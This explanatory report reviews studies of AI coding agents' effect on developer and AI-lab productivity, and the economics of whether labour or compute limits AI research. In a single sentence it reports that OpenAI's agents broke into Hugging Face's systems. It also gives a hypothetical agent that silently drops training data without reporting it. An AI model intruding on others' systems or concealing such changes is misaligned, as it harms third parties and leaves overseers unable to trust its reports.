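*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR with AI tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for it. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

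Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers were free to ignore the AI, so they must often have used it when it didn't help. Screen recordings show that they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

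Becker and colleagues measured the time taken on tasks that the developers had chosen in advance. Counting lines of code, a cruder measure, would have given the opposite result and shown a large gain, because developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work.

In an earlier trial at Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers the same task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. METR's developers may have lost time because they worked on code they already knew very well, while the Google engineers worked on a set task. Better tools are unlikely to explain the difference, since Google's were older, dating from the summer of 2024.

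### Why developers' enthusiasm spoiled the next trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so either result could be due to chance.

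METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time needed for five of them but make no difference to the rest. Using AI would save a quarter of the total time. But if the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, a randomized trial will find no saving, because random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit.

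METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers couldn't say how long each task had taken because they ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked.

METR concludes that AI probably sped these developers up by more than its figures show, and that AI helped them more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial showed that they could be badly wrong about AI's overall effect, so the size of the bias in METR's figures is unknown.

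Other methods don't require anyone to give up AI, but someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) did this for seven of its technical staff, using records of their work with Claude Code in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these numbers as a loose upper limit on the productivity gain, which it believes was substantially lower.

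Time savings can overstate how much AI helps, because people also use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026), in a survey of 349 technical workers, gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive data display. If the display would have taken ten hours by hand and AI builds it in one, the work looks ten times faster. But if the researcher would otherwise have made a plain chart, the gain is only how much more useful the display is than the chart. METR therefore asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed.

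### Twice as many changes at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed one company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored.

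Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure at the level of use reached in April 2026. The gain was about 12% when a developer started and grew with use. However, the developers chose when to start. Two methods that compare them only with coworkers who had not yet started give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

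The gain in pull requests does not seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet managers' targets, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Quality is harder to judge. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues regard both as nearly flat and see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But counting reversals only captures faults that somebody noticed and considered serious enough to undo, so it would miss code that works now but will be hard to change later.

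The merge rate is also less informative than it was, because the company changed how it reviewed code. The number of pull requests increased 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers increased 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review grew from 19% of pull requests to 84%.

He and colleagues describe their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was keen on AI, didn't limit developers' spending on it and had many new projects. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, about twenty times as much as nine months earlier.

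### From lines of code to software that people use

Pull requests are only proposals to change software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to release. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from one year earlier, because apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete tools adopted in 2022 and agents adopted in 2025.

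| Stage of the work | Output, as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These are averages of each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The total amount of code may therefore have grown by much less than the averages in the table. Eastwood also explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the most independent agents can't release software themselves, so the figure for releases leaves out any contribution from them.

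Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each stage. They describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is worthless without extra human effort to go with it. If the amount of code grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by:

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

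Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which output at the next stage rises when code increases by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is one half, twice as much code gives 1.21 times the output, ten times as much gives 1.26 times, and even an unlimited supply gives no more than that.

The formula assumes that people do not move from writing code to reviewing it. If they did, more of the gain would carry through. The formula also can't show that a shortage of human effort caused the whole decline. Some of the extra lines may have been unnecessary, as the 47% increase in METR's trial suggests. This could explain much of the drop from 17.3 to 2.8, but it is less likely to explain the drop from 2.5 to 1.3 at the later stages.

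Review takes some of the human effort, as it did at the company He and colleagues describe. Integration takes more, because changes that work separately may fail together, and someone has to choose between conflicting designs. Developers also have to find out what users want. Demirer and colleagues say that testing, polishing and adjusting an app to suit its market may remain slow even when code takes little effort to produce. Brooks thought this was the hardest part of software development, and an agent can't do it just by writing code faster.

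The last limit is demand. Demirer and colleagues looked at Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome browser's store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose sharply at Apple and Chrome, rose less on Google Play and hardly changed on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. These figures exclude software that companies write for their own use, which might have benefited more.

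### Old programs and new ones

In He and colleagues' study of one company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. The projects in METR's first trial were about ten years old on average and had 1.1 million lines of code. An agent with room for 20,000 lines can read less than 2% of a program that size at once.

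Old programs also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. A developer may know that an odd-looking line must stay because a large customer relies on it, but an agent that doesn't know this might tidy it up. The developers in METR's study reported that AI lacked this kind of knowledge. They also had less to gain from help, since after five years they already knew where to look. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

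METR's second trial doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Its new recruits included people with smaller and newer projects, yet their estimated time saving was 4%, compared with 18% for the returning developers. The confidence intervals overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance. The study by He and colleagues also can't fully separate the effect of a project's age from that of its programming language, because the company's older code was mostly in Ruby and the newer code was in languages such as TypeScript and Python. The translation of Bun shows that a project's size alone doesn't always stop agents.

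### What carries over to an AI laboratory

The 19% slowdown is a poor guide to an AI laboratory today because it was measured with early-2025 tools, among people with only moderate experience of them, on code that was unusually hard for AI to help with. The company that He and colleagues studied is a closer match, since a laboratory also has keen users and generous access to models, and its researchers often write new code for a single experiment. The company's records also cover stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but end in April 2026. None of these productivity studies covers models released since then, so they may understate the current gain.

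Lack of demand should matter much less in a laboratory. Researchers use the experiments they write, so an experiment can be useful even if nobody else runs it. A program that runs once also needs less tidying than one that colleagues will maintain for ten years.

Review is harder to skip for experiments than for apps, because a mistake can produce a believable wrong answer instead of a crash. For example, a new training recipe may get credit for a gain that came from a longer training run. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. For contributors classed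 as "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Public projects may not reflect how companies treat their private code, where a mistake could affect their next model.

AI companies usually publish figures for the early stages of this process, such as the share of their code that AI writes. Demirer and colleagues' results show that such figures are a poor guide to the final output, which for an AI lab is reliable experimental results and better models.

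## How much of AI research is software engineering?

An AI laboratory gains from coding agents only to the extent that they can do its work. The best estimate of how much they can do is rough and comes from 2024 interviews with researchers, which suggested that agents able to write and debug experiments could take over about half of some people's working hours. Records that OpenAI published in 2026 make the share harder to estimate, because they show its agents doing worse at some kinds of engineering than at analysing results.

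### Six phases of the work

Economists often study automation by dividing jobs into tasks, using O*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations. Epoch AI found O*NET too vague for AI research. The first task listed for the closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", is to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve computer hardware and software, which describes almost everything an AI engineer does.

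Epoch AI divides its list of over sixty tasks into six phases. Most examples below come from the experiment described earlier, in which a researcher suspects that raising the learning rate more slowly would produce a better model.

| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put people and chips | Choose whether to use a promising recipe in a much larger model |
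| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Plan how many small models to train and how to compare them |
| Build | Code and datasets | Change the training program so that the learning rate rises more slowly |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watch the six training runs and restart one that crashes |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, their use by customers, outside research | Work out whether the new recipe won by more than chance |
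| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress, decisions | Write a memo with the main results |

Software work appears in at least three of the six phases. The Build phase is software engineering under any definition. Much of Run is too, since it includes keeping large clusters of chips working and the service stable for users. Design covers engineering specifications as well as research ideas.

Counting tasks won't show how much of the working day software engineering takes up, though. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times. It also divided tasks that need research taste (skill at judging which ideas are worth pursuing) more finely than others, because people disagree about them. A simple count would therefore probably exaggerate how much of the job is judgement.

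Epoch AI's automation scores show what "automating a task" can mean. At 3 out of 5, AI does large pieces of the task under close direction and a person puts them together. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. A researcher could have agents scoring 4 on every coding task and still spend all day supervising them.

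The list describes research as people do it now. Some tasks might disappear instead of being automated, since agents may have no use for memos that summarise results. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future systems could improve AI by methods that don't resemble human research, in which case the list would leave out important work.

### What eight researchers said in 2024

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives the full results of Epoch AI's interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. According to Epoch AI's summary, the interviewees found that forming a hypothesis was quick and implementing it was slow, but a project needed both.

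Two of the eight were very optimistic about automation and expected that within five years agents would write the code and run the experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Based on how they said they spent their time, Owen concluded that such agents could automate at least half of their current work. At the other extreme, one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. None of the eight expected automation over those five years to focus on analysing results.

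The figure of one half comes from a few people's descriptions of their jobs, and nobody timed their work. It is also a share of hours, and one participant warned that the effect of automation might be much larger or smaller than that share. High-level planning took relatively little time but had a large effect on whether a project succeeded. An agent that codes a poor idea in an hour instead of a week saves the researcher time but doesn't improve the idea.

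Handing the coding to an AI agent can also make the rest of the research harder. Some participants thought researchers needed to know an implementation in detail. For example, an agent might drop the longest documents from the training data to prevent a crash and not report it. A researcher who had written the code would know about the missing documents and might suspect them when the model did badly on long texts, while someone who received only the results might blame the learning rate.

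### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI published two accounts of how its research staff use coding agents, on 6 September and 18 November 2026. For the September account, OpenAI sorted the agents' output tokens into Epoch AI's categories. In January, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. Code remained by far the largest use, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers*.

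These figures can't show how much of AI research is software engineering, because choosing between two projects may take one sentence, while the code for the chosen project takes 10,000 lines. They also cover only what agents did, and people may have spent most of the same months in meetings. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the figures probably include more engineering than a study of scientists alone would find.

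Researchers' use of the agents grew rapidly. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day in mid-August and, according to OpenAI, $2,400 a day in October. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, in the November account, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. That is about 46 hours, or roughly two agents running continuously for each researcher.

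An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, and some of those 46 hours must have gone into failed attempts. But the agents have replaced at least one kind of human work. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. OpenAI also found fewer requests in one of its main internal help channels, with no sign that people were asking elsewhere.

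The mix of human work can change for reasons largely unrelated to automation. From January to September, the documented time that OpenAI staff spent on safety and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, rose by 77%. The company attributes this to new hires and to researchers who switched fields. The growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

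### How often the agents succeed

To measure success, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine the sessions and judge whether the agent had completed the task. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. According to the November account, the agents' rate of success without help doubled on the shorter tasks between March and October and rose even more steeply on the longer ones:

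| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent with a 46% success rate can save a researcher time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, the agent's result takes half an hour to check, and the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. The average time is then half an hour plus 54% of three hours, or about 2.1 hours. At a 25% success rate, it would be 2.75 hours, a saving of only 15 minutes. If checking took an hour and a half, using the agent with the 46% success rate would take about 3.1 hours on average, longer than doing the task by hand.

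These rates are less certain than they look. The September charts left out every session whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If 40 of 100 sessions are classified as successes, 40 as failures and 20 as unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. As Naam points out, the method also changed between the two accounts, so the November figures aren't a direct continuation of the September charts.

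The researchers also chose the agents' tasks, and OpenAI warns that some of the rise may reflect changes in those choices. If they gave agents equal numbers of two kinds of task, with success rates of 79% and 25%, the overall rate would be 52%. If they later gave the agents four of the easier kind for every one of the harder kind, the overall rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. Something like this may have happened, since monitoring and technical help were among the fastest-growing uses up to August, and the agents do both well. But OpenAI reports that researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the rate. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

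In September, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a success rate of 35% on tasks of less than one day only because the intern is allowed human help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September account needed a person to step in at least once.

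All of these figures come from a company that sells coding agents. No outside body has audited the figures, and press reports repeat them without checking. Still, a company that only wanted to advertise its agents would probably not have published a 25% success rate. Google has released a similar chart for its own staff. Naam estimates from the two datasets that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate corrects for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. These estimates give some reason to think OpenAI's results aren't peculiar to one company, though Google's data are self-reported too.

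### Why some engineering scores below analysis

Engineering is not what agents do best at OpenAI, as it would be if AI had solved coding and only judgement were left. The table compares their success rates with the expectations Owen drew from the 2024 interviews, though the categories match only loosely.

| Kind of work | Success rate at OpenAI, 2026 | How easy to automate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Easier |
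| Answering technical questions | 72% | Not rated |
| Communication | 69% | Not rated |
| Analysis | 58% | Harder |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Easier for prototypes, unclear for large systems |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Unclear |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% | Not rated |
| Code for running models and serving them to users | 25% | Unclear |

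The rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure are from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October. The rates for technical questions and environments are from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The interviewees were right about monitoring. They also seem to have been right to doubt that AI would quickly master large systems, but analysis looks easier for AI than they expected.

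Part of the difference may come from task size. "Analysis" could mean plotting the results of six small runs, while a change to the serving code might affect thousands of machines. Unless the tasks are equally long, the rates can't show that analysis is easier than engineering.

Standards may also differ between tasks. People notice when serving code is wrong because it crashes, slows down or gives different output. A summary of an experiment can be wrong and still read well, so a classifier might accept it. According to TechRadar, work that agents appeared to have finished could contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct. The rates for analysis and communication may therefore be overstated more than the rate for serving code.

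Lack of training data could explain some of the low scores. GitHub holds many small training programs but few systems that serve a leading model to millions of people, because companies keep those systems private. OpenAI could train its agents on its own code, but it has only one such code base, which changes along with the company's chips and models.

The low score for serving code counts against the idea that AI first learns tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, because a program can time this code and compare its output with the old version's. But the full check may be slow and expensive, since a quick test on one machine may miss a fault that appears only when thousands of machines share the work. Monitoring a training run suits an agent much better, because the agent has to notice that a metric has gone wrong and, often, apply a fix that someone has used before.

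The agents may also fail at engineering because engineering requires judgement. Someone who builds an environment for training a model has to decide what the model should learn and which tasks would teach that, and anticipate how the model might cheat. Writing the code may be easier than making these judgements. A system that writes good code may therefore be unable to do all the tasks in Epoch AI's Build phase, even though they are software engineering.

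### Who had the ideas

For the November account, OpenAI also asked researchers to say who had supplied the main ideas behind two of its models: GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae gives the answers by team. The researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, credited people with every central idea they named, though models had helped implement those ideas.

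Pre-training researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that a person came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training (the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour) and in safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas they named.

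These are recollections, and credit for an idea is hard to divide even between two people. If a researcher describes a half-formed plan, an agent lists five ways to complete it and the researcher picks the third, either could be credited with the idea. People may prefer to think it was theirs, but staff at a company that sells the agent may be glad to credit the agent. The question also covered only main ideas, while a model depends on thousands of smaller choices, and agents now make many of them as they write the code.

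Even the people who use AI agents most don't regard coding as a solved problem. Several researchers said that agents still lacked research taste and complained of "AI slop", work that someone had to review closely before using it at a larger scale. TechRadar lists software quality among the agents' remaining weaknesses, along with planning experiments and producing reliable results.

One pre-training researcher claimed to be better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last. The change between the two Astra models somewhat supports that doubt, though the evidence for it is a few people's accounts from one team. Improving an idea in conversation with an expert also doesn't show that an agent could have chosen the project.

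## What limits AI progress: engineers, computing power or ideas?

Better coding agents help a laboratory most when it is short of engineers, and much less when it is short of chips or of ideas worth testing. Nobody has reliably measured how much each shortage holds back AI progress, and the best-known attempt produced two opposite answers.

### When only part of the work gets faster

By Amdahl's law, the overall gain is limited when only part of the work gets faster. Suppose coding takes up 60% of AI research and agents make it ten times as fast. Work that took 100 hours then takes 40 + 6 = 46 hours, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the other 40 hours would remain, so research could go at most 2.5 times as fast.

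If coding takes up 60 hours of a 100-hour project and becomes ten times faster, the share of time spent on other work rises from 40% to 87%. Another tenfold improvement in coding would then save less than six hours, while halving the time spent on other work would save 20. OpenAI described a similar shift in September 2026, writing that the tasks that are hardest to automate would take a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power might matter more as other bottlenecks shrank.

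Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but a laboratory that can produce code easily could change that mix. In the learning-rate experiment described earlier, the researcher trained six small models. If an agent had added more detailed measurements to the training program, three might have been enough. The extra coding would then have replaced some of the computing.

### How far labour can replace chips

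Economists describe such replacement with a production function, a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs. Here the inputs are labour *L* and experiment compute *K*, the computing power spent on trying out ideas:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is the amount of research the laboratory gets done, and α is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. Demirer and colleagues used the same kind of formula for code and human effort, but here the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. The formula can't be used directly at σ = 1, but it approaches *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α) as σ approaches 1.

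The table shows how output changes when labour grows and compute stays the same. Today's labour, compute and output all equal 1, and α is 0.5.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

The first row is Amdahl's law again, because the production function becomes that law's formula when σ = 0.5. Labour's weight, 1 − α, is the share of the work that gets faster.

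With ten times the labour, the rows differ by a factor of about two. With a thousand times the labour, they differ by more than a hundred, which is why the dispute over an intelligence explosion depends on σ. If AI systems could do a researcher's job, a company could expand its research workforce enormously in a few months, but it could not expand its stock of chips nearly as fast. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips would cap what that workforce could achieve.

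The ceiling on the speedup may still be high. With α = 0.5, it is 2 when σ = 0.5, 16 when σ = 0.8 and 512 when σ = 0.9. Even if research sped up sixteenfold and then stopped accelerating, the effect would be very large. Whether σ is above or below 1 determines whether acceleration could continue without limit, but for the next few years, how far σ is below 1 matters more.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

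The best-known attempt to measure σ is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which estimates it from how companies respond to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy many more chips per employee. σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

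One study used figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. It estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58. By this measure, labour replaces compute easily.

But the compute needed for a useful experiment may grow as AI models do. A test at close to the size of a company's best model takes far more compute now than in 2018, so the same number of chips can run fewer such tests. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input was the number of near-frontier (almost full-size) experiments a company could afford. This time the estimate was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

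The same spending leads to different conclusions in the two versions because they use different prices. One uses the price of chips, which became much cheaper relative to staff. Companies shifted their budgets towards chips, as they would if chips could do some of the work of people. The other uses the price of near-frontier experiments. Companies shifted their budgets towards these even though they became more expensive relative to staff, so extra staff probably can't replace them.

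There is an argument for each version. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely, which favours the second version. The first version has better data behind it, because the second depends more heavily on a number that Whitfill and Wu had to guess.

The research compute figures rest on one report from the news site The Information, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. The paper applies this ratio to every company in every year. Because the method uses only percentage changes, a wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant. If the true ratio changed much, both estimates could be badly off. In the second version, the number of experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so the fixed ratio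 keeps this number constant for each company. Any change in experiments per employee then comes entirely from headcount, and the headcount figures don't separate researchers from sales staff.

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. This is right for the second version, but the first is less robust than they suggest. When they calculated compute prices differently, its estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, although the ceiling at 0.89 would still be in the hundreds with α at 0.5. Using only the years from 2020 gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1.

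Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. This would be expensive, but AI agents could supply the extra labour at lower cost. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

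The managers' answers would have to be very precise to distinguish between values of σ. With α at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 46% if it is 2. A manager's guess could easily be off by more than the 13 percentage points between the lowest and highest figures. Asking about ten times as many researchers would distinguish the values better, but no manager has tried such an increase.

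Newer theoretical work hasn't filled the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model from October, assumes an elasticity below 1, but between different research tasks, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. It explicitly sets aside whether experiment compute could hold back progress.

### What the companies spend

Cunningham and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, including all training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

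This appears to contradict the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used, which was one unit of research for every three of training. Epoch AI's ratio is nine units of experiments for every unit of final training. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since Epoch AI counts a large training run that never led to a product as an experiment, while Whitfill and Wu's ratio could count it as training. Still, the most important input to the measurement of σ is uncertain by a factor of up to 27.

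OpenAI could have used the same chips for larger final runs, so the 90% figure shows that it valued experiments highly. But we can't tell from the figure whether labour could have replaced those experiments. A company would spend heavily on experiments if its researchers couldn't make progress without them. It would also do so if chips were a cheaper way to make progress than hiring.

Spending is more informative about α, the weight on labour. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With that weight and σ at 1, ten times the labour gives 2.2 times the output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also sets σ at 1 but gives labour a weight of 0.7, based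 on its share of R&D spending in general. Ten times the labour then gives 5.0 times the output, more than double the first result. AI research uses far more equipment per person than most research, so the lower weight probably fits it better.

### Gains that appear only in large models

Past progress offers another way to judge how much researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Much of that progress has been algorithmic, meaning that a model of a given quality takes less compute to train. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

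Researchers took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern parts with older ones. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains from the modern parts also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gave a predicted 21.7-fold advantage over the design used before Transformers, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

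So a long list of improvements explained less than a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues found most of the rest in two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute a developer uses. One was the Transformer, which replaced an older type of network called an LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data.

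According to their extrapolation, all the changes they examined together produced a factor of 3,360 over an LSTM by 2023. The switch to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the better rule a factor of 3.7, which multiply to about 1,300. The remaining changes together contributed a factor of about 2.6.

If this is right, the past rate of progress overstates how much researchers' new ideas contributed. Much of the progress that looks like a series of discoveries came from using two discoveries on ever larger computers. AI researchers limited to a fixed set of chips would make less progress from their ideas than the past rate suggests, no matter how well they replaced experiments with reasoning.

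But the extrapolation is long, because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. The experiments also cover only pre-training, so they leave out any gains since then from reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the 22,000-fold estimate, had looked for changes in how performance improves with scale and judged them negligible.

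Small models have also improved a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of 700, which they attribute to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues had estimated a gain of less than a factor of 100 for small amounts of compute, though over different years and with much smaller models.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers found ideas suited to large models because their companies kept buying more chips. These researchers had little reason to look for ideas that work best with a fixed amount of computing power, but academic laboratories do have a reason, and they find some. Researchers who knew that no more chips were coming might search in a different direction and make more progress than past results suggest.

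### Can better researchers manage with smaller experiments?

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue that better researchers would make better use of compute. They would generate better ideas, discard weak ones before testing them, design each test more carefully and do more of the work on small models. Suppose a team would normally give each of twenty ideas a full test. A better team rejects fifteen without testing them, stops three tests a tenth of the way through because they are clearly failing, and completes the other two. Provided it kept the right two, it has done the same research with the compute of 2.3 full tests instead of 20, or about a ninth as much.

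Sceptics at Epoch AI reply that nothing can replace large experiments. An improvement that works in a small model may vanish in a large one, so every idea eventually needs a test at close to full size, and the supply of chips limits how many of those tests a company can run. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't raise this limit if the tests have to keep up with the best model, because the algorithms that would let a test use less computing power also make that model more powerful.

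The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, researchers could run a thousand times as many on the same chips as at full size. Whether this ratio is a thousand or ten doesn't affect σ, as long as it stays constant. But if AI systems doing research were better than people at extrapolating from small tests, the number of useful experiments would grow without any new chips, and the sceptics' case would be much weaker.

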